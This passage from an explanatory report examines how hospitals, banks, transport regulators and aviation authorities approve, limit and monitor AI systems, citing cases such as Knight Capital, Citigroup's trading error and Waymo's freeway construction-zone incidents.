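| 5. Signatures | The clinical safety officer approves the safety case, and the medical director accepts the remaining risk | Either refuses, or a hazard that could kill has no named owner |
| 6. Daytime use | Uses the flags for four weeks while the department is fully staffed | Any scan waits more than an hour, or the tool contributes to serious harm |
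| 7. Night use | Extends the use to nights, with the authority plan in force | Either of the above happens, the timer fails, or a new version arrives that nobody has compared with the old one |

The second-stage limit separates good tools from bad ones fairly well. A tool that misses 5.5 per cent of bleeds has about a 97 per cent chance of passing, while one that misses 12 per cent has about a 2 per cent chance.

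When the hospital reaches a stop condition, the tool goes back to the earliest stage whose evidence is in doubt. If results arrive late because of the hospital's network, for example, engineers can fix the network and repeat the third stage without testing the stored scans again. If the tool misses too many bleeds, more shadow deployment will not help, and the hospital should look for another product.

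Small hospitals may not have scans of 300 recent bleeds. Several hospitals with similar scanners and patients could pool their scans for the second stage and share the cost of the experts who check them. They cannot share the fourth stage, because each hospital has its own radiologists, screens and interruptions.

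## Authorising AI in a bank

A bank can usually switch on software that holds suspicious payments before any supervisor has examined it, whereas the overnight bleed tool needs an FDA decision before anyone can sell it in the United States. Supervisors license the bank, inspect how it manages its models and expect it to approve each one itself. The main exception is the models some banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold, which need a supervisor's permission.

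A large bank may run thousands of models, far more than a supervisor could examine. The risk also depends on how each bank uses a model. One bank might use a fraud score to choose which payments an analyst reads first, while another uses the same score to block payments automatically. But if fifty banks buy the same model, fifty teams repeat much of the same work, and none is responsible for assessing what happens if all fifty banks freeze the same employer's wage payments on the same morning.

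### Six steps for a payment model

Banks call their procedure model risk management. For 15 years its best-known description was SR 11-7, a letter that US regulators issued in 2011. In April 2026 they replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which two other bank regulators issued jointly. For a model that holds suspicious payments, the steps look roughly like this:

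1. Inventory. The bank lists every model it uses or is developing, with its version, owner, supplier and data, and the decisions that depend on it. It should also search its software contracts, because an AI feature can arrive in an update to a tool that nobody thought of as a model.
2. Tiering. The bank ranks models by materiality, which combines exposure (how much money or how many decisions a model affects) with purpose. It also considers how complex the model is and how good its data are. A model that screens a million payments a day belongs in the top tier, and one that forecasts demand for printer paper belongs at the bottom.
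3. Independent validation. People who did not build the model ask whether its design makes sense, and compare its past outputs with what really happened. They need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get something changed. The last is probably the hardest to arrange when the head of payments has already announced a launch date.
4. Approval. A committee or a senior manager accepts the model, rejects it or sets conditions.
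5. Limits on use. The bank might restrict the model to personal payments below £10,000. If it needs a model urgently, before validation is complete, it can set tighter limits and watch the results more closely.
6. Periodic review. SR 11-7 expected a review at least once a year. The new guidance sets no interval and lets the bank decide by the type of model and how often it changes. Fraudsters can change their methods within weeks, so a year would be far too long for this model.

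Conditions on a model's approval do little if nobody checks that they are met. In January 2012 JPMorgan approved a new model to estimate how much one of its trading units could lose, on the understanding that the unit would automate the calculation. According to the bank's inquiry, staff kept copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made prices look half as volatile as they were. The model halved the unit's reported risk just after the unit had gone over its limit. The unit's trades, which the model had made look safer, lost about $6 billion that year.

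US examiners have less power to insist on these steps than they used to. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors do not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. Regulators can still act if poor management of models breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe. These limits on examiners spare small banks some paperwork, but an examiner who finds an unvalidated model may have to wait for a more serious problem before acting.

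### Generative AI and agents

The three main sets of rules treat newer AI quite differently:

| | Who it covers | Generative AI and agents |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance, April 2026 | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Outside its scope; the bank chooses suitable controls |
| UK statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024 | Banks with permission to calculate capital using their own models | No special rules, but a broad definition of a model |
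| Singapore's guidelines, October 2026 | All financial institutions | Included by name; the first duties start in October 2027 |

The US regulators left generative AI and agents out of their model risk guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The least predictable systems therefore get the least guidance, though detailed rules written in April 2026 might already be out of date. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to ask the industry for information about such models. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has also given its examiners a separate framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents. OCC (2026) covers uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, and has sections on human control, suppliers and independent challenge. An examiner may therefore ask about an agent that the model risk guidance leaves out.

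In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out five principles for managing models in *SS1/23* (2023). It wrote them before most banks used generative AI, but its definition of a model includes methods that produce qualitative outputs, so a language model that summarises loan applications probably counts. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, added its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026).

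Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has the broadest rules. According to Digital Policy Alert, duties on oversight and risk management start in October 2027, and duties on controls over a system's whole life start in October 2028. The draft guidelines, as Mondaq summarised them, rated each use of AI by impact, complexity and reliance. Reliance is a useful addition to the American approach because the same fraud score is more dangerous if nobody checks it. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS will consult on further guidance for AI agents in 2027.

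A bank would be wise to keep one inventory of all its models and AI tools, whatever its local rules. Suppose a language model writes a two-line summary of each held payment for the analyst. An American bank could leave the language model out of its model inventory, yet an analyst in a hurry may read only the summary. If the summary omits that the customer has paid the same person every month for three years, the analyst may block an ordinary rent payment.

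### Three lines and one supplier

Most large banks divide responsibility for a model among three lines. The business unit that uses the model owns it and answers for its results. The risk function validates the model and can object to it. Internal audit checks whether the other two did their work properly, usually without repeating the validation.

Internal review works much less well when the bank buys the model. The supplier may treat the code, training data and method as trade secrets. Suppose it claims in a 40-page report that the model catches 90 per cent of fraud. The business unit accepts the figure. The validator cannot see the training data, so she checks that the report covers every required topic. The auditor confirms that she completed this check. Three departments have now approved the model, but all the evidence came from the company selling it.

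The Federal Reserve accepts that suppliers may withhold such details but still expects banks to validate what they buy. Singapore's rules similarly hold institutions accountable for AI from third parties, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The bank has to negotiate access to the supplier's files, and notice of every update, before it signs the contract, because being accountable does not give its validators that access.

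Even without access, the validator can learn a lot by testing the model from outside. She can run it on payments whose outcome the bank knows, as long as they date from after the supplier finished training. She can also submit the same payment twice, changing only the time of day, to see how much that affects the result. She can then compare the model with a simple one built in-house. If the two disagree mostly about payments by customers over 75, for example, she can examine those payments first.

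The validator cannot find out how the supplier's model would handle a fraud that nobody has tried yet, which is a reason to cap the size of the payments the model may release without review. If the supplier allows neither access nor testing, the risk function should refuse the model. An auditor can check whether the validation was real by asking which of its conclusions would still hold if the supplier's figures were wrong.

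### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial regulators from many countries, warned in June that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Risks from conventional software have already materialised quickly.

Knight Capital, the firm whose $460 million loss came up in the review of DeepMind's safety case, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it set out to install new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

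When the market opened on 1 August, that setting started Power Peg on the eighth server. The function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 engineers had moved the code that counted filled shares without retesting Power Peg, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning.

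The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, explained in its 2013 order why staff did not stop it sooner:

- Knight's system had sent 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg before the market opened. They were not designed as alarms, and nobody acted on them.
- The screen that showed the firm's positions raised no automatic alerts, so somebody had to notice the problem and understand it.
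- Staff had no written plan for such an incident and tried to find the fault while the system kept trading.
- They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This started Power Peg on those servers too.

The Knight account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. At the average pace that morning, the account would have passed that limit in about a second. A control that stopped all trading at $100 million would have acted after about 40 seconds. Knight would then have lost about $7 million, if losses had been in the same proportion to the positions.

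Model risk management might not have helped Knight. The US definition of a model excludes software that only follows fixed rules, so Knight's order router would not have been in the model inventory. A bank needs to check the conventional code that carries out a model's decisions as carefully as it checks the model.

### Limits set in advance

Nobody can supervise trading at this speed order by order. A person can decide in advance how much the firm can afford to lose, and software can enforce that limit during trading.

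Under the SEC's Market Access Rule, brokers with direct access to a market must have controls to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule already applied to Knight, which paid $12 million for breaking it. The rule does not explicitly require a kill switch, but FINRA recommends one and many exchanges offer them. FINRA also registers people who design trading algorithms.

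EU rules on algorithmic trading are more specific. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. After a set number of repeated trades, the system must switch a strategy off until a designated person turns it back on. Firms also need alerts within five seconds of a problem, and a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so a firm that uses its kill function late may still hold billions in shares it did not intend to buy.

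A limit works much better if it blocks an order than if it only displays a warning. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. For the rest, the trader saw a window with 711 warnings and carried on. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

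Banks can authorise AI agents to act within set limits. A bank might let an agent pay only approved suppliers, up to £20,000 an hour, and stop it automatically after ten payments to one recipient. Two people should have to approve any increase in these limits, and neither should gain from the extra payments. Singapore has a possible framework for this, SAFR. According to Fintech News Singapore, it covers how to authorise an agent's actions, when to involve a person and what to record.

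### One million payments a day

Rejecting a share order usually does little harm, but holding a payment may delay someone's rent, so a bank often wants a person to decide whether to hold it. How many people the bank needs for this depends largely on how rare fraud is.

Suppose a bank processes one million payments a day and 0.1 per cent are fraudulent. Its model detects 90 per cent of the 1,000 frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 honest payments:

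900 + 9,990 = 10,890 alerts

Only about 8 per cent of the alerts are fraud, although the model is fairly good. At five minutes each, they take about 908 hours a day. If an analyst can spend seven hours of a shift checking, the bank needs 130 analysts on duty. With fewer, it must either hurry them or leave alerts waiting:

| Analysts | Time for each alert, if they check them all | Alerts left over, if they take five minutes |
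|---|---|---|
| 130 | 5 minutes | 0 |
| 65 | 2.5 minutes | 5,430 |
| 26 | 1 minute | 8,706 |
| 13 | 30 seconds | 9,798 |

After a week, a team of 65 would have about 38,000 flagged payments waiting for review, so managers would probably ask it to work faster. An analyst who released every flagged payment without looking would still be right 92 per cent of the time.

Suppose analysts recognise 90 per cent of the frauds among their alerts when they have five minutes for each alert, and 60 per cent when they have half that time. Halving the team then lets through another 270 frauds a day. If each fraud costs £500, the bank loses £135,000 a day and saves perhaps £13,000 by doing without 65 analysts. With these invented figures, even a three-point fall in the catch rate would cancel the saving. A bank can plant errors to measure how much its own catch rate falls.

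Reducing false alarms can help as much as hiring more analysts. If the model wrongly flagged only 0.5 per cent of honest payments, about 70 analysts could spend five minutes on every alert. The easiest way to reach that rate is to hold only payments with a higher fraud score, but that lets more fraud through. Asking customers to confirm suspicious payments by text avoids some of this trade-off, but it does little for customers whom a fraudster has persuaded to pay, because they will confirm the payment too.

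Customers' own AI agents could make the problem worse. If agents made a tenth of the payments, and a model trained on human habits wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the honest ones, the bank would get nearly 14,900 alerts a day. MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol so that banks can check an agent's identity and authority, as Goh (2026) reported in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. Its chief has told customers not to give agents their passwords, which is good advice because a bank may be unable to tell an agent using a customer's password from a thief.

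Some regulators now doubt that a human in the loop is the right safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested retaining overall accountability is more important. The alert figures support their doubts, since a team of 13 would have only 30 seconds per payment. But an accountable executive can act only on what she knows, so she should get the catch rate and the time per alert every week. Britain's Senior Managers Regime gives her a personal reason to ask for them.

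### Credit decisions

A bank has to look for wrongful loan refusals itself, because the applicant may never learn that the model made a mistake, whereas a customer whose payment is held will usually complain.

Validators should compare repayment rates among people from different groups who received the same score. If women with a score of 600 repay more often than men with 600, the model scores women too low. The comparison covers only people who got a loan, because nobody knows whether the others would have repaid. Validators can also look for a version of the model that predicts repayment equally well with a smaller gap between groups. In the United States, supervisors have become less likely to ask for this work. The OCC stopped examining banks for unintended unequal outcomes in July 2025, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 bulletin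 on credit scoring models among the guidance that regulators withdrew in April.

US lenders must still tell refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal, or that they can ask for those reasons. Saying that the score was too low is not enough. For a learned model, the lender often has to estimate the reasons with separate software, whose estimates can be wrong. A validator can test a stated reason by changing the application and scoring it again. If the stated reason was too much debt, but removing most of the debt barely changes the score, the applicant got the wrong explanation.

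Under the EU's revised consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, people whose credit assessment involves automated processing can ask for a person to explain and review it. The AI Act's high-risk rules for credit scoring will follow in December 2027. The reviewer needs the applicant's payslips as well as the score, and the authority to approve the loan. The bank should also count how often reviews change the result. If 400 reviews in a row change nothing, either the model is almost always right about the people who ask for a review or the reviewers are copying it. The bank can find out which by giving reviewers a few rejected applications that it knows it should have approved.

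## Authorising AI in vehicles and aircraft

Banks mostly approve their own models, but a carmaker in Europe or Japan needs an authority's approval before selling a car. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and the states decide whether those cars may drive themselves. New UN rules are meant to work under both systems.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts with matching technical requirements, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Both cover systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those that may ask a person to take over. The manufacturer has five main duties:

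1. **Safety management system.** It must manage safety from development until the vehicles leave service, with regular internal and external audits. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, note that this reaches suppliers and software developers too.
2. **Safety case.** It must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver".
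3. **Credible tests.** It must combine simulation, track tests and road tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) and a related record on the same site, which tracks vehicle regulation, late changes to the text included a duty to document the scope and limits of each simulator.
4. **Data recording.** The vehicle must store safety data, including images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.
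5. **Reporting in service.** It must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Leaving the operational design domain counts as a reportable event even if nobody is hurt.

The rules also assume that a car does not change its driving by learning on the road, and they require a way to disable the system remotely.

The two texts have different legal effects:

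| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as EU members, the UK, Japan and South Korea | Mainly countries outside that system, such as the United States, Canada and China |
| Effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which also recognise each other's approvals | None until a country writes it into its own law |
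| Date | About 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object | Formally established on 24 June 2026; each country sets its own timetable |

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. This was wrong for Regulation No. 185, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object.

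The EU and eleven countries, including the United States and China, voted for the global regulation. A country that decides it cannot adopt the text must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the regulation into law (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In Britain, the UN rules will sit alongside the licences and authorisations of the Automated Vehicles Act.

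The rules set almost no numerical pass marks. The draft that Sidley quotes states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but does not specify how many tests would show this. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that Japan's representative told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting than on strict tests. This approach makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, but it means an approval authority must judge a long argument written by the company that wants to sell the car.

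Official guidance on how to do that is still a draft. The World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so authorities could receive their first applications before the guidance is final.

GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises working papers from autumn 2026 that show other gaps. The UK found requirements that no assessment covers. Japan wants to discuss "end-to-end" systems, in which one model handles everything from camera images to driving decisions, because investigators may be unable to work out why such a system crashed. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group want stricter rules for handing control to a person. They propose that the car must keep control until that person is ready, and reach a safe state by itself if the person does not respond in time.

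### Testing for a competent and careful driver

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 90 km/h when a car in the next lane moves in front of it at 54 km/h, so the gap closes at 10 metres per second. Would a competent and careful driver avoid the crash?

An older UN regulation, No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a simple model of such a driver. She needs 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Her braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach full strength, about 7.6 metres per second squared. In this example, she would use up the gap as follows:

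| What she is doing | Gap used |
|---|---|
| Recognising the danger and reacting | 11.5 m |
| Building up to full braking | 5.5 m |
| Braking fully until the speeds match | 3.9 m |
| Total | About 21 m |

If the gap is 25 metres when the other car noticeably starts to move over, the model driver avoids a crash, so the automated car must avoid one too. At 15 metres, she hits the other car while still going about 33 km/h faster. A crash would then be excusable under this model, though the automated car should still try to reduce its severity. But a computer that starts braking after half a second needs only about 14.5 metres, so it could avoid this crash.

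A tester could take 1,000 cut-ins from recorded traffic and keep those in which a simulated skilled and attentive driver avoids a collision. Most would remain, since such a driver crashed in only 24 of 10,000 cut-ins in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023). The tester would then run the automated car through the remaining cut-ins in a simulator and count any collision as a failure. To check the simulator, the tester would repeat a few dozen on a track, with a soft dummy in place of the other car.

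The choice of model driver affects which crashes count as excusable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) ran several models through the same 3,620 cut-ins. The Regulation No. 157 driver crashed in 349 of them, while a driver based on RSS, a set of formal rules for keeping a safe distance, crashed in 266. In at least 83 cases, therefore, a crash would be excusable under the first model and a failure under the second. The Regulation No. 157 driver had near misses, coming within a critical time of a collision, in 2,249 cases, compared with 157 for the RSS driver, mainly because the RSS driver anticipates danger earlier.

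Much of careful driving is anticipation. A good driver who sees a car catching up with a slow lorry in the next lane eases off before the car pulls out. The test should therefore count near misses and hard braking as well as collisions.

The draft guidance lets manufacturers apply the standard by comparing the system with a model driver or by assessing its behaviour directly, and it does not presume that any approach is better. A company could therefore pick the model that its car can beat most easily. An authority can prevent this by choosing two models itself before it sees any results.

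### Three different standards

"At least as good as a competent and careful driver" is a stricter test than "safer than the average driver" in some situations and a weaker one in others. The UN rules combine it with a third standard, "no unreasonable risk". These examples, all invented, show how the three can disagree:

| Fleet | Safer than average? | Competent and careful? | No unreasonable risk? |
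|---|---|---|---|
| Causes 80 per cent fewer injuries than human drivers, but sometimes drives into closed roadworks | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Drives carefully in every test, but one stolen password could stop all 3,000 cars on the road | Probably | Yes | No |
| Drives carefully in every test, but has covered only 100,000 miles | Nobody knows yet | Yes, as far as the tests go | Depends on the other evidence |

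The best argument for comparing a self-driving fleet with the average driver is that the comparison measures how many people get hurt. If a fleet would halve injuries, keeping it off the road because it makes a few strange mistakes means more people get hurt. The comparison also doesn't require a theory of good driving. But it requires millions of miles of driving, and the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. It also allows a fleet to become more dangerous for cyclists as long as it becomes safer for everyone else by a larger amount.

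The careful-driver standard protects cyclists better because it counts every crash a careful driver would have avoided as a failure. Testers can apply it before the car carries passengers. It also matches what a court would ask about a human driver after a crash. It is less useful for failures that have no human equivalent, such as those caused by a faulty software update.

"No unreasonable risk" covers those failures, including cyberattacks and faults that affect a whole fleet at once. Its weakness is that the manufacturer is the first to interpret "unreasonable". An authority should ask for the figure the manufacturer used and the name of the person who decided it was acceptable.

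The public may want more than any of these. In *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that for people to accept such a car, "It's gotta be magnitudes safer." That is a prediction about trust. It would make a poor legal minimum, because regulators would have to keep out a fleet that was only twice as safe as human drivers.

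### Federal self-certification and state permits

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes vehicle safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them. Federal law requires those standards to be specific and objective, which suits brakes and seat belts. No federal standard covers how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, but it does not approve a driving system before sale.

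It is updating its voluntary guidance and plans chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and emergency responders, but comments stay open until July 2027. NHTSA has asked to renew its crash-reporting requirement in a lighter form. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would replace much of the states' role with a federal framework.

For now, a company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers. CBS News reported that when the DMV approved a larger area for Waymo, the company still needed the Commission's approval to serve San Diego.

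Under rules California approved on 28 April 2026, a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for deployment. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

These distances are long enough to reveal a bad system but too short to show that a good one is safe. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that the rate is below about 60 per million miles, compared with about four for human drivers. Even the 500,000 miles for a lorry, if free of injury crashes, would give an upper bound of six per million.

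The new rules are more specific about emergencies. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and police can cite the company for a traffic violation. The 30-second limit covers only answering the call. A fire crew with a driverless car stopped across its hose needs to know how soon the car will move, so a city should ask for that figure too.

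Since 2018, California has also required companies with driverless permits to keep a communication link to each car, train the remote staff and give police a plan for dealing with the vehicles. Delays in remote help deserve more attention. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that some waited in the road for an answer. The UN rules do not settle what should happen in such cases either. In October 2026 the UK proposed working on requirements for what a car should do when expected remote support does not arrive.

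### Waymo and the freeways

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones on freeways in 13 reported incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Some drove past ramp closure signs, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that the company filed a software recall with NHTSA and kept the cars off freeways until it had an update. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July.

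The update did not solve the problem. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Several cars had entered another construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city it serves, but it still carries passengers on ordinary streets. It has to show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to California's freeways.

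Nusca sets this decision beside Waymo's figure of 82 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two are compatible, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways and the figure is therefore weak evidence of safety on the roads in dispute. If the standard is a careful driver, a good average also cannot excuse a mistake that almost any sober driver would avoid. The DMV's response was proportionate because it removed only one type of road from the permit.

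It is less clear what evidence should be enough to lift the bar. Suppose Waymo drives through 300 staged closures without a mistake. That shows a failure rate below 1 per cent, but a fleet that meets 200 closures a week could still wrongly enter two a week. A clean result on 3,000 varied closures, mostly in simulation, would lower that limit to about one every five weeks, if the simulator is accurate.

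Conventional software could handle some road closures. California's transport department publishes planned lane closures, and a few lines of code can keep cars away from them. The learned system would then have to recognise only closures that were unannounced or had moved, which would still include most of those caused by crashes and police operations.

### Why aviation's software rules do not fit

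Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design, including its software, before it may carry passengers. Since 2011 the main standard for this software has been DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Software that could cause a catastrophe has to meet 71 objectives.

Engineers check the links between requirements, code and tests in both directions. If the tests never run some piece of code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

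Suppose the software finds a runway in a camera image using a neural network with a million learned numbers. The code that runs the network might be a few hundred lines that multiply and add. Engineers can trace those lines to a requirement, and processing a single image executes nearly all of them. The coverage report will therefore show nearly full coverage after one test, even though that test provides almost no evidence about whether the network can find a wet runway at dusk.

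The network's behaviour depends on its million numbers, and nobody can trace each one to a requirement. Changing one might have no effect, or it might make the network miss a particular runway. DO-178C remains useful for the code around the network and for checking that the network gives the same answers on the aircraft's computer as on the one used in training. For the network itself, engineers need the kind of evidence described in AMLAS.

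### Levels of AI, and the rules that are coming

EASA sorts AI by how much it leaves to people. The examples here are illustrations:

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Extends what a person can perceive | Marks nearby aircraft on a screen |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Ranks airports for a diversion |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under a person's direction | Plans and flies a new route when the pilot asks |
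| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal, and they can change who does what | Takes over the radio while the pilot deals with a fault |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person can still override it | Flies a cargo drone with a supervisor on the ground |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no human override | Lands an aircraft that has lost its radio link |

The levels describe how work is split between people and AI, so an assessor also needs a measure of severity, like the second axis of the FDA's grid. A Level 3B drone that fails over an empty field might hurt nobody, but a Level 1A display could kill everyone on board if it failed to show a mountain.

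In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, which covers Levels 1 and 2. Consultation ran until February 2026. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general requirements to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. Its 2026 draft guidance on operations where the human may be remote or absent moves towards Level 3, but a draft does not entitle an applicant to approval.

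Industry is writing the detailed method through SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European standards organisations. Since 2019 they have worked on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It starts with models that developers train and freeze before use, so it does not cover systems that learn in flight. Developers would trace requirements to the data, the trained model and its tests, rather than to each learned number, and then show that the installed version behaves like the tested one.

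The planned publication date has slipped repeatedly. Even after publication, an industry standard becomes a reliable route to approval only when EASA or the American FAA accepts it. A company that wants to install a learned function before then has to agree the evidence with the authority case by case.

PilotEye is one of the learned functions that have come closest to approval. The Swiss company Daedalean, which also worked with EASA on early methods for assuring neural networks, developed it with the avionics maker Avidyne. The system uses cameras on a light aircraft to detect other aircraft, including those without a working transponder, and shows them to the pilot. This is Level 1 assistance, so the pilot still has to look out of the window, decide what to do and fly the aircraft.

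One camera-based warning system can detect a small aircraft such as a Cessna 172 at about two nautical miles, according to its developers. If two aircraft approach head-on at 120 knots each, that gives the pilot 30 seconds. The FAA has long used 12.5 seconds as the time a pilot needs to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way, so the warning is useful. But a camera cannot see through cloud, and a small aircraft against a busy background is hard to detect.

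If PilotEye misses an aircraft, the pilot is no worse off than without the system, provided she is still looking for traffic herself. The experiments on radiologists suggest that she may look less carefully when the screen is empty. A safety case should therefore include tests of pilots using the system on flights where it misses an aircraft.

### What a city or airport should ask

A city may have little formal power over driverless cars. In California, the state issues the permits, and a city can mostly just object or negotiate. An airport usually controls its own roads and can set conditions. In September 2025, San Francisco's airport gave Waymo a permit with three phases, first with a specialist behind the wheel, then with employees as passengers, and then with the public. Airports have even more reason to phase in driverless baggage tractors that work near aircraft.

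Before it agrees, it should get written answers to these questions:

1. **What exactly has somebody already approved?** The answer should name the software version, the roads, the weather and the authority. In the United States, part of it may be the company's own declaration.
2. **Which local conditions were missing from the tests?** An airport has police officers directing traffic, people stepping out between parked cars with luggage, and drop-off lanes that move during building work. Someone should drive a test vehicle through each of these.
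3. **Which mistakes would a careful driver not make?** The company should list every such mistake from the past year, including those that hurt nobody. A low crash rate does not answer this question.
4. **What happens if all the cars need help at once?** The city can ask for a drill in which the traffic lights fail and the remote staff have a tenth of their usual capacity.
5. **How fast can a firefighter get a car out of the way?** The company should demonstrate this with the local fire service at night, using the phone number on the car and no advance warning to its staff.
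6. **Who can close a street to the fleet, and how soon does it take effect?** The airport should test this too, since an order that reaches only 95 of 100 cars leaves five in the wrong place.
7. **What will the company report, and to whom?** A useful report gives the miles as well as the incidents, and includes near misses and blocked emergency vehicles.
8. **What would end the permission?** Both sides should agree on the events beforehand, such as one car entering a closed taxiway or two blocking an ambulance in a month.

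A company may reasonably keep its code secret, but it has little reason to refuse a drill with the fire service. If it refuses, the airport can keep the company's driverless cars at the edge of its land and run a shuttle bus with a human driver from there.

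## Monitoring, changing and withdrawing a system in service

An approval is based on tests of one version of a system, with the patients, customers or roads of that time. All of these change once the system is in use. The deployer therefore has to notice when the test evidence no longer applies, control changes to the system, and be able to keep operating without it.

### What to watch

For the overnight bleed tool, a hospital could track six things:

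| Measure | Where it comes from | When the hospital knows |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Counts of scans by scanner and patient age, scans with missing slices, share of scans flagged | Next morning |
| Override rate | The tool's log | Next morning |
| Near misses | Staff reports, such as a missed bleed that the emergency doctor noticed in time | Within days, if staff report them |
| The tool's errors | A second radiologist's reading of a random sample | After weeks |
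| Catch rate | Planted errors | After each round of tests |
| Harm | Complaints, and records of patients who came back in worse condition | Often after months |

Monitoring inputs gives the earliest warning because it doesn't require knowing the right diagnosis. If the share of flagged scans jumps from 5 to 9 per cent in a week, the provider may have changed the model, or icy pavements may have caused more head injuries, and somebody should find out which. The random sample has to include unflagged scans, or the hospital will never count the cases the system missed.

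The override rate is easy to collect and easy to misread. Suppose the tool gets 40 of every 1,000 scans wrong and radiologists catch 60 per cent of these errors, so they override it 24 times. Six months later they override it only 12 times. Leaving false overrides aside, there are two likely explanations:

- The tool now makes 20 errors and radiologists still catch 60 per cent, which leaves 8 uncorrected.
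- The tool still makes 40 errors and radiologists catch only 30 per cent, which leaves 28.

Planted errors can tell these apart. Out of 50, radiologists would catch about 30 in the first case and about 15 in the second.

### How long it takes to notice

Suppose the tool's error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent. The hospital wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard formula gives the number of cases somebody has to review:

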